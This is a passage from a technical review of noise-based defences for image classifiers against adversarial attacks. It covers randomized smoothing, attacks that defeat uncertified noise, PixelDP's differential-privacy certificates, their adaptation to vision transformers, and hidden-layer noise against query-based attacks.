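*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures, but for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 76.1% of images at an L1 radius of 3.0, against 29.2% for smoothing with uniform noise. An L1 radius of 3.0 allows fewer perturbations than an L2 radius of 3.0, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the L2 results. The method also certifies nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing because it passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, which Cohen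 and colleagues' theorem doesn't need.

### Two ways around uncertified noise

Weak noise on an unmodified network can look like an excellent defence. Dziedzic and Krishnan took networks trained on clean images, with clean accuracy of 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 76.13% on ImageNet, and attacked them with PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The attacks were not designed to overcome a defence, and they reduced accuracy to zero. Dziedzic and Krishnan then perturbed the adversarial images before classifying them, using Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise) or one of three non-random kinds of compression. At its best setting, each method brought accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The size of the perturbation affected accuracy much more than its type did.

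Noise can recover the right label because these attacks search for the smallest change that produces a wrong one, which leaves the image in an unstable spot. The largest curvature of the network's output was about ten times higher at adversarial images than at the originals. Curvature matters because if the boundary between two classes were flat, most noisy copies would stay on the adversarial image's side and keep the wrong label. Most copies can get the right label only if the wrong-label region is a small pocket or a thin sliver.

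An attacker can get around the defence, without knowing anything about the noise, by pushing the image further into the wrong class. Dziedzic and Krishnan added steadily stronger noise to an adversarial image and counted the labels over 100 draws at each strength. Weak noise left the wrong label in place, moderate noise restored the right one, and very strong noise produced unrelated labels. They call the moderate range the recovery window. As the attack distance grew, the window narrowed and then closed, while the altered picture still looked normal to a person. Beyond that point, any noise strong enough to cancel the attack also destroys the information the network needs.

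An attacker can also compute the attack through the noise, by passing each candidate image through the noisy network and accepting it only if the label is still wrong. Dziedzic and Krishnan did this with Carlini-Wagner, limited to a single adaptive step, and tested the images against defences other than the one the attacker had assumed. The CIFAR-10 results for the three kinds of noise were:

| Noise the attacker assumes | Accuracy with Gaussian noise | Accuracy with uniform noise | Accuracy with Laplace noise |
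|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.53% | 91.60% | 91.35% |
| Gaussian | 51.50% | 61.75% | 60.15% |
| Uniform | 30.15% | 48.05% | 51.55% |
| Laplace | 23.80% | 39.15% | 46.70% |

An attacker who assumed Laplace noise did best against all three, even beating an attacker who correctly assumed Gaussian noise. (Dziedzic and Krishnan's summary gives 23.8% as the maximum accuracy after this attack, but their full results go up to 46.7%.) The same attack left at most 24.6% accuracy under the three compression methods. On ImageNet it left 29.76% under Gaussian noise and 50.00% under Laplace noise.

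The attacks transfer because the defences all work in roughly the same way, moving the image a short distance so that it might land back in the right class. An image far enough inside the wrong class resists all of them, and an attack built to withstand stronger noise has to push the image further in. On CIFAR-10 the Laplace noise had a standard deviation of about 0.042, compared with 0.03 for the Gaussian noise. Strength can't fully explain why the Laplace-based attack transferred better, though, because it still transferred much better on ImageNet, where the two noises were almost equally strong.

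One experiment added uniform noise to 100 CIFAR-10 images and classified each by majority vote over many noise draws. An attacker who optimised over equally many draws, with unlimited adaptive steps, drove accuracy to zero. A defender who used a single draw kept about 40% accuracy or more. Voting had looked helpful against an attack unaware of the noise, where 128 draws brought accuracy to within three points of the clean figure. But it also makes the defender's output steadier, which helps an attacker who averages over draws too.

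None of these results breaks a smoothing certificate, which holds against every attack within its radius. The vulnerable defences add uncertified noise at prediction time to networks that never trained with it. Such networks can't tolerate much noise. On unaltered pictures, Dziedzic and Krishnan's CIFAR-10 network scored 92.59% under uniform noise of 0.03 but only 70.67% at 0.1. Certifying noise that weak would achieve little, because with $\sigma = 0.03$ even a class predicted on 99.9% of draws gets a radius of only 0.09. Networks need noise training or a denoiser to stay accurate at larger values of $\sigma$.

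### What the randomness contributes

Even EOT is often unnecessary against random defences. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) took five defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT and attacked them without it. With retuned step sizes and, in some cases, more steps, the ordinary attacks succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. The noise is redrawn at each step, so many small steps average it out much as EOT does. EOT became useful when the noise was strong. Two targeted attacks on an ImageNet network smoothed with $\sigma = 0.5$ each used 1,000 gradient computations. The one with 100 steps and 10 draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, and the one with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded 34.8% of the time.

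Gao and colleagues also argue that random input defences gain robustness by making the network less reliable, and lose it again as the network learns to handle the noise. They prove this for a simple problem with one number as input. The two classes follow bell curves centred at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds noise with a mean of 1, to represent transformations that shift the input as well as randomise it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

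| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, boundary unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, boundary retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, vote over very many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column shows the measure Gao and colleagues use, and by that measure the noise helps until retraining and voting cancel the benefit. But here the noise lowers robust accuracy from the start. A larger share of the correct inputs survives only because the noisy classifier gets fewer inputs right to begin with.

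Their experiments support this. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, targeted attacks almost never succeeded against networks that had noise of $\sigma = 0.3$ or more added to their input but had not trained with it. After fine-tuning on noisy images, the networks were far more accurate, but the attacks also succeeded far more often.

The simple problem leaves out the main way smoothing can help, because its boundary is a single point, and Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes nothing. Deep networks have curved boundaries, which noise training and voting can move further from the images. Gao and colleagues accept that smoothing still works for certification. Their attacks on smoothed ImageNet networks are consistent with the certificates, since an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can move a 224-by-224 picture by about 12 in L2, several times the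 largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' results.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues tested whether unpredictability improves robustness. They gave a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier the same set of noise samples for every prediction, which made it deterministic. Under PGD attack, its robust accuracy matched that of the random version once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the image. The benefit therefore came from combining predictions across noisy copies, and fresh noise added nothing measurable.

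Fresh noise can even hurt if the attacker can retry. If a random classifier labels an adversarial image correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it labels the image correctly on all of 20 independent attempts is only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so retrying the same image doesn't help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues found that smoothing with fresh noise lost accuracy under repeated attempts even with 100 draws per prediction.

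Some random input defences can provide some robustness. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that random image transformations gave no real robustness on Imagenette but substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, and that adversarial training further increased robustness on CIFAR-10.

### Weak noise against query-based attacks

The unpredictability of input noise is much more useful against attackers who can't compute gradients. On ImageNet, Small Noise Defense, a one-line method from Byun and colleagues, cut the average success rate of six query-based attacks from 87.9% to 10.0% using noise with $\sigma = 0.01$. The attacks were limited to 20,000 queries per image and an L2 budget of 5. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.13% to 75.47%.

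Such weak noise can do this because many of these attacks work close to the boundary between classes. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ changed the predicted label of about 2% of clean images, but about a quarter of the images submitted by four label-only attacks. An attacker who sees scores has a related problem, because each step depends on a tiny difference between two scores, and the noise can easily change the scores by more than that.

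*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) finds that the outcome depends on the ratio of $\nu$, the standard deviation of the defender's noise, to $\mu$, the size of the attacker's trial step. The attacker compares two noisy scores, as in Nguyen and colleagues' analysis of hidden layers. When the noise is on the input, the two gradients in the formula from that analysis are the same and cancel, leaving a noise-to-signal variance ratio of $2\nu^2/\mu^2$. Under the same linear approximation, the attacker misjudges about 4% of steps when $\nu$ is a tenth of $\mu$, 30% when they are equal, and 49% when $\nu$ is twenty times $\mu$.

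For attacks that estimate gradients, Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries needed, and this bound grows in proportion to $(\nu/\mu + 0.71)^2$. An upper bound can't show that an attack must be slow, so the case for the defence depends on the experiments. In these, attacks failed more often as $\nu/\mu$ rose, with the noise size $\nu$ fixed and the trial steps $\mu$ made smaller.

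An attacker can respond by taking larger steps. On CIFAR-10, NES, an attack that estimates gradients from score differences, almost never failed when the step size $\mu$ and the noise level $\nu$ were both 0.01. But larger steps make the gradient estimate cruder. On ImageNet, raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. A defender therefore wants $\nu$ to exceed the largest step the attacker can use effectively, which again requires a network that tolerates stronger noise. Qin and colleagues get one by fine-tuning on noisy pictures or by starting from an adversarially trained network.

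They then let the attacker tune both the step size and the number of repeated queries. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the attacks failed on these shares of images:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | NES fails | Square Attack fails | ImageNet clean accuracy | NES fails | Square Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 74.90% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise, $\nu = 0.02$ | 93.60% | 5.0% | 11.6% | 73.00% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
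| Fine-tuning, then noise, $\nu = 0.05$ | 92.40% | 51.6% | 37.8% | 71.15% | 42.1% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training alone | 89.48% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 61.60% | 72.4% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise, $\nu = 0.05$ | 87.40% | 84.2% | 73.0% | 58.15% | 86.4% | 38.6% |

These tuned attacks still succeeded on at least three quarters of the images when noise was added to an unmodified network, which makes Byun and colleagues' main result look fragile. Adding noise to an adversarially trained network helped most against Square Attack, whose failure rate rose by about 23 percentage points on both datasets. The failure rate of NES rose by only 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on ImageNet.

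Repeating queries to average out the noise helps some attacks more than others. Qin and colleagues conclude that it has a limited effect, which is fair for NES on CIFAR-10, where ten repeats lowered the failure rate from 48.4% to 34.2% but successful attacks needed four times as many queries. Repeating queries helped Square Attack far more. Within the same limit of 10,000 queries, ten repeats cut its failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%, and its successful attacks used fewer queries on average than they did without repeats.

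Whether averaging helps the attacker also depends on the query budget. Byun and colleagues tested it with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, against noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 queries, averaging over five repeats lowered the attack's success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%, because it left fewer queries for making progress. With 200,000 queries, averaging over 20 repeats raised the success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%.

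An attacker can also get gradients from a substitute network instead of relying on the noisy answers. Byun and colleagues tried a hybrid attack that combines such gradients with queries, and weak noise alone could not stop it. Combining the noise with adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%, or to 16.4% excluding images the network had misclassified from the start.

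## Noise after one early layer, sized to prove robustness

Noise inside a network can also come with a certificate if there is a limit on how far an attacker can move the activations where the noise enters. PixelDP, which Lecuyer and colleagues published a year before Cohen and colleagues' theorem, works this way. It usually adds noise right after the first convolution and calculates the noise strength from the size of attack it has to withstand.

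### From differential privacy to a stable label

The proof comes from differential privacy, a method for answering questions about a database without exposing any one person's record. It adds enough noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any answer. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a small change to the pixels barely changes the probabilities of the network's outputs, an attacker limited to small changes can do little to change its prediction.

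Write the noisy network as $A(x) = h(g(x) + Z)$, where $g$ is the part before the noise $Z$ and $h$ is the part after it. The network is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for attacks of size $L$ if, for any two images $x$ and $x'$ at most $L$ apart and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$\mathbb{P}(A(x) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{P}(A(x') \in S) + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the factor by which a probability can change, and $\delta$ allows a small extra amount on top. (Earlier sections used the same letters for attack budgets and noise.) PixelDP turns this into a certificate in four steps:

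1. Bound the sensitivity of $g$, the largest change in the activations per unit of change in the image. For attacks measured in the $p$-norm and Gaussian noise, this is
$$\Delta_{p,2} = \max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_p}$$
2. Add independent Gaussian noise to every activation, with standard deviation
$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\frac{\Delta_{p,2}\,L}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon \le 1$$
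3. Run the network on many draws, average each class's score, and work out a margin of error for each average.
4. Check that the top class $k$ leads by enough:
$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] > e^{2\varepsilon} \max_{i \neq k} \mathbb{E}[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

$A_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$, between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the noise. In practice, the check uses the lowest plausible average for class $k$ and the highest plausible average for each rival.

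The condition in step 4 comes from the worst an attacker can do. An attack of size $L$ cannot lower the top class's average below $(\mathbb{E}[A_k] - \delta)/e^{\varepsilon}$ or raise any other class's average above $e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A_i] + \delta$. If the top class would still be ahead at these bounds, no attack of that size can change the label.

The experiments use $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which makes $\sigma$ about 2.54 times $\Delta L$. A network with sensitivity 1, built for L2 attacks of size 0.1, gets noise with $\sigma = 0.254$. A class with an average score of 0.9 passes the check if the next-highest class averages 0.05, which makes the right-hand side 0.56, but fails if that class averages 0.1, which raises the right-hand side to 0.92.

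The certified attack size can differ from image to image even though the noise is fixed. For a given $\sigma$, halving the attack size halves $\varepsilon$, so PixelDP computes the largest attack size at which each image still passes. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which comes only from the limited number of draws and is separate from the $\delta$ in the formula.

### Why later layers can't undo the guarantee

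The layers in $h$ receive only noisy activations. Any set of final outputs corresponds to the set of noisy activations that $h$ maps into it, and the privacy bound already covers every set of noisy activations. The bound therefore covers the final outputs too, whatever $h$ computes. This is the post-processing property of differential privacy. It allows $h$ to have any depth, and it is why Lecuyer and colleagues consider one calibrated noise layer enough, whereas RSE adds noise before every convolution.

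A skip connection that carries activations around the noise layer invalidates the robustness proof, because $h$ then receives some activations without noise. At worst, $h$ could learn to ignore the noisy activations and classify from the clean ones, which would leave the network as easy to attack as an undefended one. Residual networks have many skip connections, but those that start after the noise layer are harmless because they carry only noisy activations.

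### Where PixelDP can put its noise

Lecuyer and colleagues describe four places to add noise. The image is the simplest, since no layer comes before the noise and so the sensitivity is exactly 1.

Sizing noise added after the first layer requires calculating that layer's sensitivity. If the layer is linear, this is easy for L2 attacks because the sensitivity is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. For L-infinity attacks, a tight bound is hard to compute, and PixelDP uses crude substitutes. Its CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size 0.06, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 22%.

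For noise deeper in the network, the usual method multiplies the bounds of all the layers before it:

$$\Delta(f_1 \circ f_2) \le \Delta(f_1)\,\Delta(f_2)$$

Multiplying the layers' sensitivities gives a safe bound, but often one that is far too high, because different layers may stretch their inputs in different directions. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the original input, so their true sensitivity is 1, but the product of their separate sensitivities is 4, and PixelDP would add four times as much noise as it needs. With five such pairs, the product is 1,024. ReLU doesn't loosen the bound, since its sensitivity is 1, but batch normalisation doesn't seem to allow a useful bound at all. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early.

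The remaining placement is after the first convolution of an autoencoder, a separate small network trained to reproduce its input. The autoencoder's output goes to an ordinary classifier, and by post-processing, the guarantee covers both networks. Lecuyer and colleagues used this placement for ImageNet. They froze the autoencoder and fine-tuned an existing Inception-v3 classifier for 20,000 steps instead of training one from scratch.

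Any trainable layer before the noise can learn to amplify its signal until the noise has little effect, and in PixelDP this absorption would also weaken the certificate. If training raised the first layer's sensitivity from 1 to 10, noise that had covered attacks of size 0.1 would cover only attacks of size 0.01. PixelDP therefore adjusts the weights before the noise after every training step to keep their sensitivity at 1 or below. The signal can't outgrow the noise, so the later layers have to learn to work with noisy activations. Training without the noise would also avoid absorption, but Lecuyer and colleagues found that networks trained this way had almost no certified accuracy.

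A designer can also add noise in two places. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, add it to both the input and a hidden layer. If the two noise sources alone would cover attacks of size $\kappa$ and $\varphi$, their combined bound is

$$\frac{\kappa\varphi}{\kappa + \varphi}$$

With $\kappa = \varphi = 0.2$ this is 0.1, less than either source gives alone. The formula counts each noise source as a separate observation of the image, and two observations reveal more than one. When the hidden layer receives only the noisy image, post-processing preserves the full guarantee from the input noise, so the smaller figure is lower than it needs to be.

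### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Clean accuracy falls quickly as the design attack size $L$ rises. Lecuyer and colleagues report these results for L2 attacks, with the autoencoder on ImageNet and noise after the first convolution elsewhere:

| Design attack size $L$ | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | SVHN (photographed house numbers) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 77.5% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
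| 0.1 | 68.3% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.3 | 57.7% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 28.2% | 11% |

The last MNIST figure is about the accuracy of random guessing. These attack sizes are small. An L2 change of 0.1 could shift one pixel value by about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

On ImageNet, the network built for $L = 0.1$ had a certified accuracy of 59% at a radius of 0.09, and the network built for 0.3 had 40% at a radius of 0.2. More noise helps only at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, the network built for 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.03. The one built for 0.1 then led up to about 0.14, and the one built for 0.3 led after that.

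PixelDP did much better under attack than its certificates guaranteed. Lecuyer and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack, with gradients averaged over 20 noise draws. At an L2 attack size of 0.5, the undefended ImageNet network's accuracy fell to 11%, while the PixelDP network built for attacks of size 0.1 stayed above 60%. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP roughly matched Mądry and colleagues' network against L2 attacks up to about 1.2. A stronger attack might close some of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, but the certificate is also looser than necessary.

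An application that can decline to act on some images can use the certificates to decide which ones to act on. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP certified a radius of at least 0.05 for more than 60% of images, and its labels for those images were 93.9% accurate. Under attacks of size up to 1.1, these labels were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those from Mądry and colleagues' network.

### Vision transformers and absorbed noise

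A vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers called a token, and its attention blocks update each token using information from the others. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted PixelDP to this architecture in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, and they first had to decide where to add the noise.

Standard attention has no global sensitivity bound. It weights tokens using products of the tokens themselves, so the same small change can have a larger effect when the tokens are larger, and nothing limits their size. Bounds exist for tokens within a fixed range. During training, however, PixelDP has to enforce a simple limit on the effect of a change to the pixels, which these bounds don't provide.

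The patch embedding, which turns patches into tokens, is linear. Yan and colleagues add the noise right after it and reset the embedding's sensitivity to 1 after every training step, as PixelDP does with a first convolution.

Yan and colleagues also tried putting the noise after the first attention block, on SVHN. Accuracy stayed close to the undefended network's 97% at every noise setting, with both Gaussian and Laplace noise. With the noise after the patch embedding, accuracy fell from 95% to 20% over the same range of Gaussian settings, and 20% is the score for always answering with the most common digit. They conclude that the network had learned during training to compensate for the noise after the attention block. The steady accuracy there doesn't show that the network resists attacks. Its robustness can't be certified without a sensitivity bound, and they report no attacks on it, so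 any uncertified robustness is unknown.

The placement after the patch embedding gives real certificates at a high price. Yan and colleagues trained a small transformer with 4-by-4 patches on CIFAR-10 and compared it with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with noise after its first convolution. The accuracies below are for a single noise draw:

| Network and noise | Undefended | $L = 0.03$ | $L = 0.1$ | $L = 0.3$ | $L = 1.0$ |
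|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gaussian | 94.48% | 91.62% | 82.99% | 68.10% | 45.98% |
| ResNet-50, Laplace | 94.48% | 85.26% | 79.19% | 65.26% | 49.38% |
| Transformer, Gaussian | 92.92% | 84.81% | 70.17% | 42.98% | 21.58% |
| Transformer, Laplace | 92.92% | 28.87% | 18.48% | 11.67% | 10.38% |
| Transformer, Laplace, repaired | 92.92% | 85.50% | 80.28% | 54.66% | 31.31% |

At $L = 0.1$, Gaussian noise lowered the transformer's accuracy by about 23 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 11. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences in the table mean little.

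On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues kept PixelDP's autoencoder and changed the classifier behind it. At $L = 0.1$, Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by about 4 points for both Inception-v3 (77.81% to 73.70%) and a larger transformer, ViT-Base (81.14% to 76.95%). With the noise in the autoencoder, a better classifier raises accuracy at every noise level without changing the guarantee. Their Inception-v3 result is 5.4 points higher than the original PixelDP figure for the same design attack size.

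### The Laplace collapse and its repair

The transformer's collapse with Laplace noise is odd because that noise was weaker, with a standard deviation of $1.41L$ compared with $2.54L$ for the Gaussian noise. Yan and colleagues traced the collapse to the constraint on the weights.

PixelDP's Laplace proof needs a bound on L1 sensitivity, the total absolute change in the activations per unit of total absolute change in the pixels. For a convolution, PixelDP adds up the absolute values of all the weights attached to each colour channel and scales the weights so that the largest total is 1. Each pixel is multiplied by all of those weights when the convolution slides one pixel at a time, but the patches in a patch embedding don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only a sixteenth of them. The bound is therefore much too strict for a patch embedding, and enforcing it shrinks the signal.

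Yan and colleagues estimate how much weaker the signal becomes than under the Gaussian constraint, which limits the largest singular value. For randomly initialised weights the ratio is roughly

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{M} + \sqrt{N}}$$

where $M$ is the number of filters, $N$ is the number of inputs to each filter, and $C$ is the number of weights per colour channel. The transformer has $M = 192$, $N = 48$ and $C = 3{,}072$, which gives 118, and the measured ratio was 123. For ResNet-50 the formula gives 35 and the measurement was 38. At $L = 0.03$, the transformer's signal was only about 4% as strong as the noise, compared with 2.4 times as strong under the Gaussian constraint. The estimate applies only at the start of training. In one run the ratio fell from 137 to about 54 within 20 epochs, then stayed near 55.

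A control experiment changed only the constraint. With Laplace noise at $L = 0.03$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.87% under PixelDP's bound, 70.83% under the exact L1 bound, and 85.50% under the singular-value limit. This is strong evidence that the constraint caused the collapse. However, the repaired network still collapsed on SVHN at $L = 1.0$.

The repair also left the network without a valid certificate, because the Laplace proof requires an L1 bound but the singular-value limit gives an L2 bound. The usual conversion from L2 to L1 multiplies the required noise by the square root of the number of activations, which is a factor of about 111 for the transformer's 12,288 activations at that point.

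Yan and colleagues avoid this by adapting an existing result on Laplace noise. With sensitivity 1 and Laplace noise of scale $b$, which has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,b$, the network is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for attacks of size $L$ with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{L^2}{2b^2} + \frac{L}{b}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

The number of activations doesn't appear because the amount an attack can reveal is a sum of independent random terms, one per activation, and the typical size of that sum depends on the L2 length of the change. The older proof allows for every term taking its worst value at once, which is very unlikely. However, the newer proof needs the extra $\delta$, which PixelDP's original Laplace proof doesn't.

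For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of $3.73L$, which is 1.47 times the Gaussian requirement, so Gaussian noise is still the better choice against L2 attacks. The new proof is useful mainly because it can certify the repaired networks without retraining them. The repaired network built for a nominal $L = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 69.12% at a radius of 0.02 and 64.34% at 0.03.

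Adversarial training raises these certificates further, at least for Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, adding it to otherwise identical training increased certified accuracy from 45.04% to 53.34% at a radius of 0.05, and from 32.67% to 43.37% at 0.10. Adversarial training without the noise layer provides no such certificate, but it did better against actual attacks. At an L2 size of 0.5, it scored 52.26% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 41.52% with the noise layer. Its clean accuracy was also 9 points higher.

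### What moving the noise inside gains over input noise

For pure L2 certificates, noise on the input does better. Yan and colleagues trained the same small transformer on CIFAR-10 with ordinary randomized smoothing and compared it with a repaired Laplace network of nearly equal accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy | Certified at 0.02 | Certified at 0.03 | Certified at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the input | 81.57% | 77.63% | 77.01% | 75.75% |
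| Repaired Laplace noise after the patch embedding | 81.14% | 69.27% | 64.41% | 51.65% |

Certified accuracy at 0.05 was still only 57.66% with Gaussian noise after the patch embedding, at the same strength as the input noise (0.254), so Laplace noise isn't the only reason for the gap.

Much of the difference comes from the proofs. With two classes and noise of 0.254, the winning class must get about 58% of the draws to certify a radius of 0.05 under Cohen and colleagues' formula, and about 77% under PixelDP's condition with $\delta = 0.05$. Cohen and colleagues rewrote PixelDP's radius in their own notation, with the best choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for each image. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this radius is about 0.20, compared with 0.64 from their theorem. In this form, PixelDP's radius cannot exceed about $0.57\sigma$, even if every draw gives the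 same label.

The loose proof isn't an unavoidable cost of hidden noise. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, derived Cohen and colleagues' radius from a more precise form of differential privacy. The result they rely on covers Gaussian noise added to any function with a known L2 sensitivity. Noise after a layer with sensitivity $\Delta$ can therefore have the certified radius

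$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2\Delta}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Even with this better proof, moving Gaussian noise past one linear layer can't improve on what input noise could certify. Let the layer have weights $W$ and sensitivity at most 1. Take an image with input noise of strength $\sigma$, apply $W$, and add extra Gaussian noise with covariance $\sigma^2(I - WW^{\top})$. The total noise has covariance

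$$\sigma^2 WW^{\top} + \sigma^2(I - WW^{\top}) = \sigma^2 I$$

which is exactly the noise a designer would have added after the layer. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows random classifiers, so the extra noise can count as part of the classifier. Anything certifiable with noise after the layer is therefore certifiable with input noise of the same strength, and the input version is free to leave the extra noise out. Hidden noise could still win in practice if it made training easier, but the transformer results give no sign of that.

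Putting the noise much deeper can save time, because the layers before it need to run only once per image. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, made this possible by building the early layers so that they preserve L2 distances. The sensitivity is then 1 by design, and multiplying bounds no longer loosens them. They moved the noise through an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with these results at $\sigma = 0.5$:

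| Distance-preserving layers before the noise | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Average certified radius | Time to certify an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise on the input) | 93.15% | 68.24% | 0.564 | 12.7 s |
| 1 | 93.15% | 68.89% | 0.562 | 13.0 s |
| 5 | 91.26% | 68.09% | 0.561 | 9.6 s |
| 9 | 86.92% | 66.68% | 0.533 | 7.8 s |
| 13 | 79.40% | 62.14% | 0.485 | 5.8 s |

Moving the noise past one layer changed almost nothing. With the noise five layers in, certification was about a quarter faster and the average radius was nearly the same. With 13 layers constrained to preserve distances, accuracy fell to 79.40% even without noise, so the constraint itself caused much of the loss. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these layers limit what the network can learn and are harder to train, partly because they can't use batch normalisation.

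## Noise at one internal layer without a proof

A designer who doesn't need a proof of robustness can add noise at any depth of any trained network, because there is no need to bound how far an attack can move the activations before the noise. The only evidence of robustness then comes from testing the network against attacks. The randomized feature defence adds noise to an already trained network to confuse attackers who can see only its outputs. Other designs retrain some or all of the network with the noise in place and aim to withstand white-box attacks too.

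### The randomized feature defence

Nguyen and colleagues add fresh Gaussian noise to the activations of a chosen layer each time the network runs, without changing the trained weights. Their algorithm accepts a list of layers, so it can also add noise to several.

The analysis assumes that the noise doesn't change the network's average output, and it counts an attack as successful if the average output gives the wrong label. Every adversarial example for the original network is therefore still an adversarial example for the noisy one, and the defence only makes these examples harder to find.

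Nguyen and colleagues' theorem concerns an attacker who tries random steps and watches the lead $\ell$ of the correct class. The chance of misjudging a step grows with the ratio from the variance formula, $r = 2v\|\nabla_h \ell\|^2 / (\mu\|\nabla_x \ell\|^2)$, where $v$ is the variance of the hidden noise and $\mu$ that of the step. If the network is nearly linear over such short distances, the chance is

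$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt r}$$

At $r = 1$, the chance is 25%. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise raises the chance to 35%, and a second doubling raises it to 42%.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the gradient ratio in VGG19 rose after the attacker altered the image by one gradient step towards misclassification. The same noise therefore misleads the attacker more as the attack progresses.

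The theorem doesn't cover attackers who see only labels. These attackers typically test whether moving the image a certain distance in a new direction changes its label, and noise makes the result unreliable near the decision boundary. Nguyen and colleagues found no closed formula for how this affects the attacker's whole search.

### Hidden noise against input noise at equal clean accuracy

For a fair comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tuned both defences to the same nominal loss of clean accuracy. At a nominal 2% on CIFAR-10 (in practice 1.4 to 2.1 points), accuracy under attack with 10,000 queries per image was:

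| Network | Square: input noise | Square: hidden noise | NES: input noise | NES: hidden noise | SignHunt: input noise | SignHunt: hidden noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 27.1% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 77.9% | 21.8% | 42.4% |
| ResNet50 | 48.8% | 52.8% | 85.4% | 86.2% | 26.0% | 30.6% |
| ViT | 61.2% | 62.7% | 87.0% | 85.6% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| DeiT (a second vision transformer) | 67.6% | 67.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 39.2% | 43.4% |

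Hidden noise roughly doubled VGG19's accuracy under Square Attack and SignHunt. In the other networks the gains were small or mixed, except under SignHunt. At a nominal 4% loss of clean accuracy, input noise was slightly better than hidden noise under Square Attack for both ResNet50 (54.8% versus 53.4%) and DeiT (68.8% versus 66.1%). On ImageNet, hidden noise's advantage on VGG19 under Square Attack was 14.7 points at a 1% loss but only 4.4 points at 2%, because input noise worked better when it was stronger.

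Input noise did better than hidden noise against SignFlip, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. VGG19 kept 86.0% accuracy with input noise and 76.5% with hidden noise, at almost identical clean accuracy. ResNet50 kept 85.5% and 82.5%. On this evidence, a service that returns only labels has little reason to move the noise from the input to a hidden layer.

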